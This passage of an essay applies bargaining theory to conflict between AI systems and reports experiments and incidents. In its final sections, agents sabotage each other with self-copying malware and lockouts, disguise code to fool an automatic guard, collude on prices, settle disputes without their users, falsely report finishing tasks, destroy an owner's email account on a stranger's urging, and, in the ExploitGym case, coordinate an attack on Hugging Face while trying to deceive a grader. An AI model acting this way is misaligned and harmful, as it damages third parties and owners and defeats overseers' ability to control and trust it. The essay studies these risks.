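Rivals may also fight if attacking first improves a side's odds enough. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and war would destroy 0.10 of the disputed value for A and 0.15 for B. A will hold back only if peace gives it a share of at least 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. B wins with probability 0.55 if it strikes first, so it needs at least 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. Together they need 1.05, but there is only 1 to share. In general, no peaceful division is stable if the difference between A's chances of winning when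 it strikes first and when it strikes second exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the difference is 0.30 and the combined losses are 0.25.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused many wars by themselves. European leaders greatly exaggerated the advantages of attack in July 1914, but even they didn't think one side would always want to strike no matter how they settled their disputes. They had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

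A long peace between AI systems would be weak evidence that they will stay at peace, because their weapons could change from one month to the next. A surprise digital attack might also lock an opponent out of its own machines before it could respond. But an agent with copies of itself in places its rival can't find would survive the attack and could retaliate, much as missile submarines allow a nuclear state to answer a first strike. Secure copies therefore reduce the risk of war by making a surprise attack less rewarding. They also increase it, because their owner would lose less by fighting, which narrows the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war.

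### Prizes that are hard to share

If a prize can't be divided, A must get either 0 or 1. Both lie outside the range from 0.50 to 0.75, so whichever side would get nothing prefers to fight. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. A dispute over which prince should take it led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

Fearon is sceptical that indivisible prizes explain war, because there are usually ways to share them. One side can pay the other, link the dispute to a different one, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts among families. A lottery that gave A the prize six times in ten would have the same odds as a war, without the damage. But if A lost the draw, it would have a reason to reject the result, because it would be left with nothing while a war would still be worth 0.50 to it. Powell (2006) concludes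 that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem, not a separate explanation for war.

A single data centre is a weak example of a prize that rivals can't divide, because two agents can split its machines, take turns using them, or compensate each other with compute elsewhere. A better example is control over whose aims the next, more powerful model will serve. One side might win that control and keep it. The new model could perhaps give weight to both sides' aims, but each side would have to trust that training had produced the agreed mixture and that the other hadn't kept a hidden means of control. The contest over the next model also combines the other difficulties, because whoever controls it may gain a large and lasting advantage.

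### Commitment races

The bargaining range usually contains many possible deals, and the two sides disagree about which is best. In the example that opened this section, A would like 0.74 and B would like A to accept 0.51. Each side can gain by making itself unable to settle for less, as long as the other finds out in time. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at the same time, they crash.

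Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that AI systems which choose purely by expected consequences may have an incentive to commit themselves as early as possible, and that commitments made too soon can end in disaster. He describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, though he later called the problem one of the most important to think about. A more destructive war makes more deals better than fighting for both sides, but it also increases what a side can gain by committing first, which could intensify the race.

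AI systems may be unusually good at binding themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent severe conflict between AI systems, suggests in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an AI system could deploy another agent that has to follow instructions outsiders can inspect. In its example, two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before they can verify what the other has done. The demands add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down.

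Each system could instead promise to demand 60 per cent only if its rival hasn't made an incompatible commitment. The Center explains that this may not help, because a system might expect its rival to demand more if the rival knows the system will back down. The system may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment.

Another possible defence is to make excessive demands unprofitable. If a system considers an even split fair and its rival demands 60 per cent, it can accept with a probability slightly below five in six and otherwise let the talks fail. If the rival gets nothing when talks fail, its average share is slightly below 50 per cent, so it gains nothing by asking for more. This works only if the two have similar ideas of fairness. A system that sincerely considers 60 per cent its fair share will regard the refusals as aggression, which it may have committed itself to punishing.

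Nobody has shown that sufficiently intelligent systems would reliably avoid these traps. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve (2025)* claimed that they would, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and hoped only that a small overlap between demands needn't escalate to disaster. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on limiting agents' power to commit and on keeping people involved in decisions. Both could slow the race, but a developer that accepts such limits when others don't may weaken its own agent's bargaining position.

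### Threats

In a commitment race, war results from incompatible demands for the prize. A threat adds harm that is useful only as pressure. One agent might tell another that it will shut down a city's power unless it receives 20 more units of compute. If the target gives in, the threatener loses almost nothing by having made the threat. If the target refuses, the threatener gains nothing in that dispute by carrying out the threat, so it has to convince the target that it would do so anyway. It can do this through reputation or a binding commitment. The worst outcome occurs when the threatener has bound itself to act if refused and the target has bound itself never to yield.

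Threats target something the other side values, so an agent that cares about human welfare can be threatened with harm to people, unlike one that cares only about proving theorems. In an earlier preface to its research programme, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that threats against altruistic values, whether from powerful AI agents or from people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. This is a judgement about priorities and comes without a probability, but it identifies a real drawback of making AI systems care about bystanders. Caring about a city's people would give these systems more reason to avoid harming the city, but it would also give their enemies more reason to threaten it.

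One remedy the Center studies is a surrogate goal. The target adopts a new aim that nobody else cares about, such as preserving a meaningless file, and becomes exactly as willing to make concessions to protect the file as it was to protect the city's power supply. If deleting the file is easier than attacking the grid, a threatener will prefer to threaten the file. Neither side's bargaining position changes, but the city keeps its electricity if the talks fail.

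This is an example of what the Center calls a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In another example, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor, and one of them would set off a doomsday device if the talks failed. They could agree in advance that if their demands prove incompatible, both will try to take over without using such a device. They would still fight, but the war would be less destructive.

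The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such methods without being told to. But if failure would do less harm, a side may be tempted to demand more, and its counterpart may refuse to take part for that reason. Surrogate goals may also have to be in place before any other commitments. Developers could rule them out by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no human able to give it. These methods are still only proposals, and the Center reports that current models mostly reason poorly about them.

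### Goldstein's argument about AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses Fearon's model to argue that peace between people and AI systems would be unusually hard to maintain. He considers systems with roughly human levels of power, because bargaining theory is of little use for opponents as unequal as people and ants. He also has to explain how separate AI systems could act together as one side, perhaps through a government of their own or a loosely coordinated revolt. An argument about war between two individual agents doesn't need this step. The rest of his argument has three main premises, which don't apply equally well to wars between AI systems.

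His premise about information is that people and AI systems would disagree about who would win, because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, there are no past wars to learn from, and people can't see how an AI system reaches its decisions. The two sides may also analyse evidence differently, and people may be overconfident because they think of AI as just a tool. Two AI systems would lack precedents too, but their reasoning might differ less, especially if they were copies of the same model. Fearon accepts that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, and two copies come closer to this than a person and a machine. Each copy could still have private information about its own access and defences. Human overconfidence would matter only if the systems' human principals decided whether to fight.

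Goldstein's second premise is that power will shift towards AI. He expects systems to improve as developers use more data and compute, sometimes in sudden jumps, and possibly by improving themselves. Sudden jumps worry him most because gradual changes leave more room for continuous renegotiation. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent such a jump. The premise applies only partly to war between AI systems. Humanity would keep losing ground to AI because its abilities change slowly, but two AI systems can both improve, and one that falls behind this month may have good reason to expect to catch up. On Epoch AI's index, no released model has kept the lead for much more than three months since early 2024. That weakens the case for a preventive attack until one side seems about to make a breakthrough that the other can't match.

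Two of the bargains that Goldstein considers especially difficult would require AI systems to accept an off-switch or to stop improving themselves. Either concession to people would directly reduce the AI systems' power. Two AI systems could make such concessions mutual, with each limiting its growth to the same degree. They would still need to verify the limits, and equal limits would favour whichever side was already ahead.

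The last premise concerns how far a war spreads once it has begun. Goldstein treats restraint as a coordination game, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | The other side wages total war | The other side wages limited war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You wage total war** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **You wage limited war** | 0 | 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. According to the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Goldstein follows, enemies often restrain themselves without an explicit agreement by using focal points, limits that stand out to both sides, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein argues that most such limits depend on symmetry. If AI systems have no civilians, cities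 or territory, people can't offer to spare them in return for the safety of their own. Attacking AI systems may also mean attacking data centres inside human cities. Goldstein's proposed remedies include giving AI systems a territory, for which he suggests Antarctica, and publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers.

This premise mostly fails for two AI systems, because both have weights, backups and data centres, so each can spare the other's and expect the same in return. People and AI lack this symmetry, so a war between two AI systems might be easier to limit than one between AI and humanity. But the limits would protect what the AI systems value. A rule against destroying stored weights, for example, would not protect a hospital's electricity supply. The systems' own interests would give them reason to spare the grid only to the extent that they depended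 on it or on the industry it powers.

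## Why AI systems might settle peacefully

Two rivals can avoid a war if they can divide what they are disputing in a way both prefer to fighting, and if each trusts the other to keep to the division. In Fearon's model such a division usually exists, so trust is harder to achieve. States have to judge each other by promises and visible preparations. AI systems might be able to judge each other more accurately, because an AI system is a set of files that another system can read.

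### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study trust with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the freight company's agent and the insurer's agent each decide once, at the same moment, whether to attack the other's machines. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use payoffs that fit this case:

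| Payoff to you | The other agent holds back | The other agent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You hold back** | 2 | −1 |
| **You attack** | 3 | 0 |

An agent that attacks earns 3 instead of 2 if the other holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 0, although each would get 2 if both held back.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each side submits a program that can read the other side's program before it acts. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it, both get 2. If one side submits any other program, the other side's program defects, and the side that deviated gets at most 0. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*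 (2022), the idea of a program that cooperates only with its own copies goes back to 1984.

This would solve the gunslingers' problem, because the punishment comes at the same time as the betrayal and doesn't depend on the victim surviving.

Comparing texts is a crude test, since one extra space in a program would be enough to start a war. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, and study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does. Oesterheld (2018) proposed such a program in *Robust program equilibrium*. It cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. The small probability stops two copies of the program from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last simulated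 program always cooperates, and each program before it copies that choice, so both sides cooperate. An opponent that always attacks would get only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average against this program.

In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell described a stricter program, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can defect against this program while it cooperates, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other if the length limit is generous enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem: if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find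 it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed a game between two programs that can read each other's code. The first defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the second cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When they play each other, the first defects and the second cooperates. An agent that cooperates by default can therefore lose even when it can read all of its opponent's code.

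Reading each other's code also doesn't determine how the agents divide the prize. Tennenholtz proved that any outcome of a game can be a program equilibrium if it gives each side at least as much as that side could secure against hostile opponents. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 1, that includes every split in the bargaining range. If A submits a program that requires 0.70 for A and B submits one that allows A only 0.55, the texts differ and both programs carry out their punishments, so the race to commit first would still be dangerous. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, so two suspicious agents could attack each other even though each can read the other's code.

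### What one network can learn about another

These results concern short programs, while a modern AI system consists of billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can work out just by reading them. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to get from their toy programs to large neural networks. Even ordinary code has proved hard to analyse automatically. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and analysing it worked so badly that the top finishers ignored it.

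Language models read code much better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could tell if each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84 per cent of the time even after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

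They also had agents built on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped them. Only the deceptive agents often used feints, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative type and the deceptive type could each form a stable population. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers drove out both, even though agents could read each other's programs.

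Two agents with unreadable weights could still put a disputed resource under the control of a short program that both can read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a related approach, using language models to approximately interpret each other's policies. But such a program controls only the actions that go through it, so an agent could accept a peaceful program for the four data centres and still attack from a server that its rival doesn't know about.

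Partial knowledge may be enough for peace. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of eight programs an imperfect signal about which of the others it was facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the signal removed, from 0 to 1. They also varied how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every population they simulated reached full cooperation. Programs that had to be only 50 per cent sure cooperated from 0.14 with one kind of signal and from 0.07 with another. Programs that had to be certain needed complete transparency. The sharp threshold is encouraging, but each program's opponent was always one of eight known programs, and a real rival could be running almost any program.

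The same paper contains the strongest argument against expecting peace from AI systems that can read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always swap its program for one that acts differently but that the opponent can't tell apart from the original, the stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are the same as if nobody could read anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both sides attack. An agent can make such a swap by showing its rival one set of weights and running another. Testing the weights it shows doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards.

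Inspection is also risky, because an agent that hands over its weights lets its rival look for weaknesses in them or run them. Privacy-preserving monitoring, which Hammond and colleagues list as a research direction, might let a rival check one promise without learning everything else. Secure chips could perhaps certify which weights they are running, if both sides trusted the manufacturer, but this would provide no information about other machines. Verification would be easiest between copies of the same model, which share the same weights and would need to check only each other's instructions, tools and hidden resources.

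### Merging two aims into one

Two AI systems could stop being rivals by building a successor that pursues both their aims and giving it their resources. The successor would score how well each possible outcome serves each aim, multiply the two scores by agreed weights, add them and choose the outcome with the highest total.

Suppose system A's goal is to prove theorems, system B's goal is to move freight, and they dispute a stock of chips and a group of warehouses. Out of a total of 100 points for each system, the chips are worth 80 to A and 30 to B, and the warehouses are worth 20 to A and 70 to B. Splitting both resources in half gives each system 50 points. A successor that weighted the two goals equally would use the chips for theorems and the warehouses for freight, which is worth 80 points to A and 70 to B.

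The weights have to reflect what each system could get by fighting. Suppose winning everything is worth 100 points to either system, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and fighting would lose A 10 points and B 15. War is then worth 50 points to A and 25 to B, and both do much better by merging with equal weights. If A's chance is 0.9, war is worth 80 points to A, so A gains nothing by merging with equal weights and will demand a larger weight. When A's weight reaches 7/9, or about 0.78, the warehouses add as much to the total when used for A's goals (20 × 7/9) as when used for B's (70 × 2/9). The successor is then indifferent between the two uses, and A and B can agree in advance to divide the warehouses.

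| A's chance of winning | War is worth | Weight on A's aim | What the successor does | Merging is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 50 to A, 25 to B | 0.50 | Chips for A's aim, warehouses for B's | 80 to A, 70 to B |
| 0.9 | 80 to A, −5 to B | 0.78 | Chips and half the warehouses for A's aim | 90 to A, 35 to B |

Both rows are at or close to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting.

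B would also have to trust that the successor was designed precisely. If A's weight came out at 0.80 instead of 0.78, the successor would use everything for theorems and B would get nothing. Developers train a neural network and then try to find out what it learned to pursue, rather than setting weights like these directly, and their tests may miss a difference of 0.02. A fixed rule for dividing the resources would be less sensitive to small errors, but B would still have to check that the successor would obey it. The handover is also risky, because whichever system gives up its resources first is vulnerable until the other follows, although the two could proceed in small steps.

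Principals may also forbid their AI systems to merge. A freight company would be unlikely to let its agent build a successor that worked partly for an insurer, and a state would be even less likely to let its military AI merge with an enemy's. An agent that obeyed its principal would have to refuse. Merging is therefore a more realistic settlement for systems that have escaped human control.

### Agreeing on who would win

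Good forecasting would remove some causes of war even between rivals that don't trust each other. AI systems could forecast a war by simulating it thousands of times before deciding whether to start it. Rivals can disagree about the odds and still make a deal if their disagreement is smaller than their combined losses from fighting. In the earlier example, the two estimates of A's chance of winning differed by 0.30 and war would have destroyed 0.25 of the prize, so the gap was slightly too wide for a deal. If better forecasts cut the gap to 0.15, a settlement would be possible.

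But a rival that is better at forecasting is probably also better at hiding or faking its strength, and it is unclear whether deception or detection will improve faster. The modest scores of the deceptive Kimi K2 agents are only weak evidence that deception would fail in a real conflict, because their opponents could read their programs, while an enemy would hide its plans.

### Sharing compute and paying compensation

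AI systems can share compute by the second and electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and they can pay each other electronically at almost no cost. Transferring resources in small amounts also reduces the need for trust. Suppose B offers A 20 units of compute to leave a data centre alone. If B hands over all 20 at once, A can take them and attack anyway. If B provides 0.2 units a day for 100 days, it never risks more than one day's instalment, and A loses the rest as soon as it attacks. The arrangement weakens towards the end, when A has little left to lose, so an open-ended one would be safer.

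This argument is convincing for routine disputes over capacity. It is weaker when the payment shifts the balance of power, as a payment in chips would, or when the dispute is over control of the next model. Paying with money would avoid shifting the balance in this way, but an agent needs its principal's permission to spend it, and payments depend on banks and networks that a war might disable.

### Fear of retaliation

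Nuclear states have avoided all-out war with each other partly because each expects an attack to bring devastating retaliation. AI systems might deter each other in the same way, but only if the victim can identify its attacker and can still strike back.

Suppose A would gain 20 units by attacking B and lose 50 if B retaliated. A will hold back if the chance of retaliation is above 40 per cent. If B has a 50 per cent chance of identifying its attacker and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of keeping enough forces to respond, the chance of retaliation is only 25 per cent and A can expect to gain by attacking. If both chances are 80 per cent, the chance of retaliation is 64 per cent and A is better off at peace.

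Secure backups could give AI systems the means to strike back after an attack, but identifying the attacker looks harder. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from, whereas a digital attack can pass through other people's machines or look like a fault. In a world with ten comparable AI systems, the victim of an anonymous attack has nine suspects. If it retaliates against the wrong one, it starts a second war, and if it waits for proof, it may lose the ability to respond.

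Rapid change also makes deterrence less reliable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI rivalry between states to nuclear rivalry and warns that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Rivals that use AI systems to deter each other would face the same problem.

Deterrence may also fail to prevent smaller wars. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. They kept the war limited, but a limited war between AI systems could still cut off a city's power.

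### Peace at people's expense

Some of the people most worried about AI expect AI systems to cooperate with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book argues that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*). Yudkowsky had earlier rejected the idea that people could protect themselves by creating many equally powerful systems with different goals. He thinks such systems would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so couldn't join agreements that depend on reading it.

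*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* reaches a similar conclusion with weaker assumptions. The essay accepts that AI systems might build trust by inspecting each other's code but calls this "totally unnecessary" for an alliance. One reader compared people to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other. The nations communicate better with each other than with the leader, and they see through the scheme. The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 is a historical precedent, where European rivals agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African ruler present.

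Others think that rivalry between AI systems would protect people. Wu hopes so because a system might, out of self-interest, block an attack on humanity that would benefit its rivals more than itself. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published *Gaming the Future*, a book that expresses the hope that a variety of AI systems could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies that AI systems might respect such checks among themselves and still act as an unchecked government towards people.

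James Miller suggests that AI systems might leave people's property alone because any system that helped take it could become a later victim. He compares them to a human coalition that agrees to kill everyone over 80 and share out their wealth. Even if the members promised to do this only once, none could be sure of not being in the next group of victims, so they would be safer respecting everyone's property. But Miller adds that AI systems might be able to rewrite their own code to make such a promise binding. The risk therefore protects people outside the coalition less if AI systems are good at keeping promises to each other.

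AI systems would therefore side with each other only if they could make reliable agreements, had little loyalty to their principals, and stood to gain more from excluding people than from trading with them. An AI system that does what its principal intends wouldn't join such an alliance, and it might warn people about the others. Systems with similar abilities could also have conflicting interests, since each member of an alliance would still want the largest share for itself.

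Most of the arguments for peace depend on AI systems being able to read a rival's weights, design a trustworthy successor or predict a war's result, so these arguments become stronger as the systems become more capable. An AI system doesn't need any of these skills to shut down a power station. There could be a period when AI systems can do serious damage but can't yet verify each other's promises, and war between them seems most likely then.

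Developers who hide AI agents from each other would make secret deals harder, but they would also take away one of the agents' best means of avoiding a fight. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in their game to represent collusion, for example between an AI system and another that is supposed to report its misbehaviour, and they suggest that designers control how much agents can learn about one another. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on mutual transparency as a way to build trust, but they also list collusion as a danger to safety schemes in which one AI system checks another. A possible compromise is to let agents verify a few specific promises, such as leaving each other's power supply alone, through a channel that people can read.

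## What experiments and incidents show about AI agents in conflict

AI agents have already fought each other, though with little at stake. In the clearest case, the fight over code mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model contradictory orders about one piece of software without telling them about each other. The agents could have asked a person what to do, but they began by sabotaging each other.

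### Three agents and one program

The software was a backend, the part of a program that runs on a server out of users' sight. It was written in the programming language Python, and each agent had to rewrite it in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The three agents worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers), and all of them could change the program on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. It based the test on behaviour it had seen in real-world use.

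The agents quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. The malware could copy itself and became more aggressive as the fight went on. One agent running the Opus 4.6 model planned to disguise its Rust program as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's automatic guard would leave it alone.

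These agents mistook a contradiction between two sets of orders for hostility, whereas bargaining theory usually starts with two rivals that know what they are fighting about. An agent that doesn't know it has a rival can't offer it a deal. Some agents weighed the harm they might do. One running Mythos Preview considered locking the others out and called this very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but the alternative it saw was an endless fight that would make the program unusable.

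Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A fight ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop; the fourth group never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

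A truce usually began when an agent worked out that the others were attacking it because their orders conflicted with its own. The agents then left each other written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had shown integrity and that it had "behaved badly". Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated so often because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

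The 98 per cent figure measures how the fights ended and leaves out some of what happened before then. In some runs, agents using Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview won by force, then restored their rivals' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. In a software project, the winner can restore a rival's account in seconds. If the lockout had stopped a city's water pumps, restoring access two hours later would have helped much less.

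Even a low failure rate makes at least one failure likely over many disputes. If 2 per cent of disputes failed to end in a truce, and disputes were independent, a firm whose agents had 50 disputes would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure. A failure need not be violent, since some fights ended without a truce because agents gave up.

Anthropic gave the agents incompatible goals, so the experiment is not evidence that such goals would arise on their own. At least some agents also had administrator rights, which made lockouts easy. But nobody told the agents to use force, so the test is relevant to the second premise, that rivals fail to settle. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often failed to settle on this narrow task, while Mythos 5 almost always settled.

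### A contest in place of a fight

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to decide who would own the code, and measured how well the program performed in each language. In one case, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the code.

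Like the lotteries in Fearon's example, the tournament gave one side a prize that was hard to share. It did much less harm than the sabotage, and the losers kept their word although they could have gone back to fighting. It also resembles the idea that AI systems might forecast the result of a war instead of fighting it, but the tournament measured the quality of the programs rather than the agents' strength.

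The users of the losing agents had asked for a Go program and a TypeScript program, and they got neither. The agents settled the dispute without asking the users. Anthropic regards this as a trade-off, because the independence that lets agents resolve a dispute also weakens human oversight. These users lost only software, but agents that settle a dispute over electricity in the same way might give up something people need much more.

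### A jammed queue and a price cartel

Copies of a model often make the same choice in the same situation. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their separate branches of a project the same name. But similar reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

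Similar agents can also disable a shared system without attacking anyone. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Frequent requests might help one agent if the others wait, but they help nobody if every agent makes them.

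Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on common rules could prevent such jams, if the agents are inclined to cooperate. But agents that can agree on rules can also agree on prices. In the pricing game mentioned earlier, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competitors in such a market normally undercut each other until the price is close to cost. But one of the agents with a private channel wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round those agents had agreed on a minimum price.

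Claude agents fought over a Python program but colluded over prices. A likely reason is that the sellers knew about each other from the start and could all gain from a higher price, whereas the agents with the program didn't know about each other, and at most one of them could carry out its order in full.

### Lies and strangers

A truce depends on agents telling true messages from false ones. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted sources. The reports partly overlapped, so a careful reader could catch a lie, but nobody told the agent that one source was lying at a fixed rate. Newer models did better. As the source lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Agents this easily misled might attack the wrong opponent,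 and the agents in the code fight had already disguised their malware as someone else's.

People can mislead agents too. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email account and long-term memory, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. The researchers talked to them by email and on the chat service Discord. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and picked up unsafe practices from each other. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

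One agent, Ash, agreed to keep a stranger's fictional password secret. The stranger, who had no authority over Ash, then asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. The stranger kept pressing, and after checking twice that the stranger was sure, Ash reset its email account, which damaged its owner's property and cut off Ash's access to its mail.

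This suggests that an outsider could start a fight between two firms' agents by turning one against the other, even if the firms have no quarrel. But the attackers in this study were people, and the agents rarely took the initiative. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when they had orders to act on their own. Shapira and colleagues also ignored the software's security advice, which says that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to an agent. They set out to prove that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do.

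### Seven hundred agents on one side

By July 2026, other agents were working for days without asking anyone. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how they behave. In about five days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

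Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had found a way to calculate the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way. Hundreds therefore tried to find out how to deceive the grader, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find clues there.

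The agents were wrong about the grader. According to METR, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The attack, like the fight over the Python program, resulted from a false belief about someone else.

OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Damage does not seem to have been their goal. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. METR describes an agent that found it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, but continued with the rest of the attack. A few days before the attack began, heavy traffic from agents accidentally knocked out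 an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages, much as the agents in Anthropic's test had jammed the job queue.

### How the agents organised themselves

One agent did much of the early coordination and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. They also invented rules for shared work, under which a file could have an owner and any agent could call for a hold or a veto. These rules worked unevenly. When the owner of a shared file vanished, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the missing file, and the owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. METR also found that some agents' disagreements over shared work turned into conflicts. One agent discovered that someone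 had overwritten its code despite a hold and decided to change it back.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages so that others could check who sent them. METR counted 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages. A signature proves only that a message comes from the holder of a particular key, not that the sender will keep a promise. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

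Some agents sacrificed their own chances of success to help the group learn how the grader worked. This required experiments that could make the volunteer fail its own task, and coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little working time left. One reluctant agent agreed after another argued that the reluctant agent's task was already lost and that the result could help hundreds of others. METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

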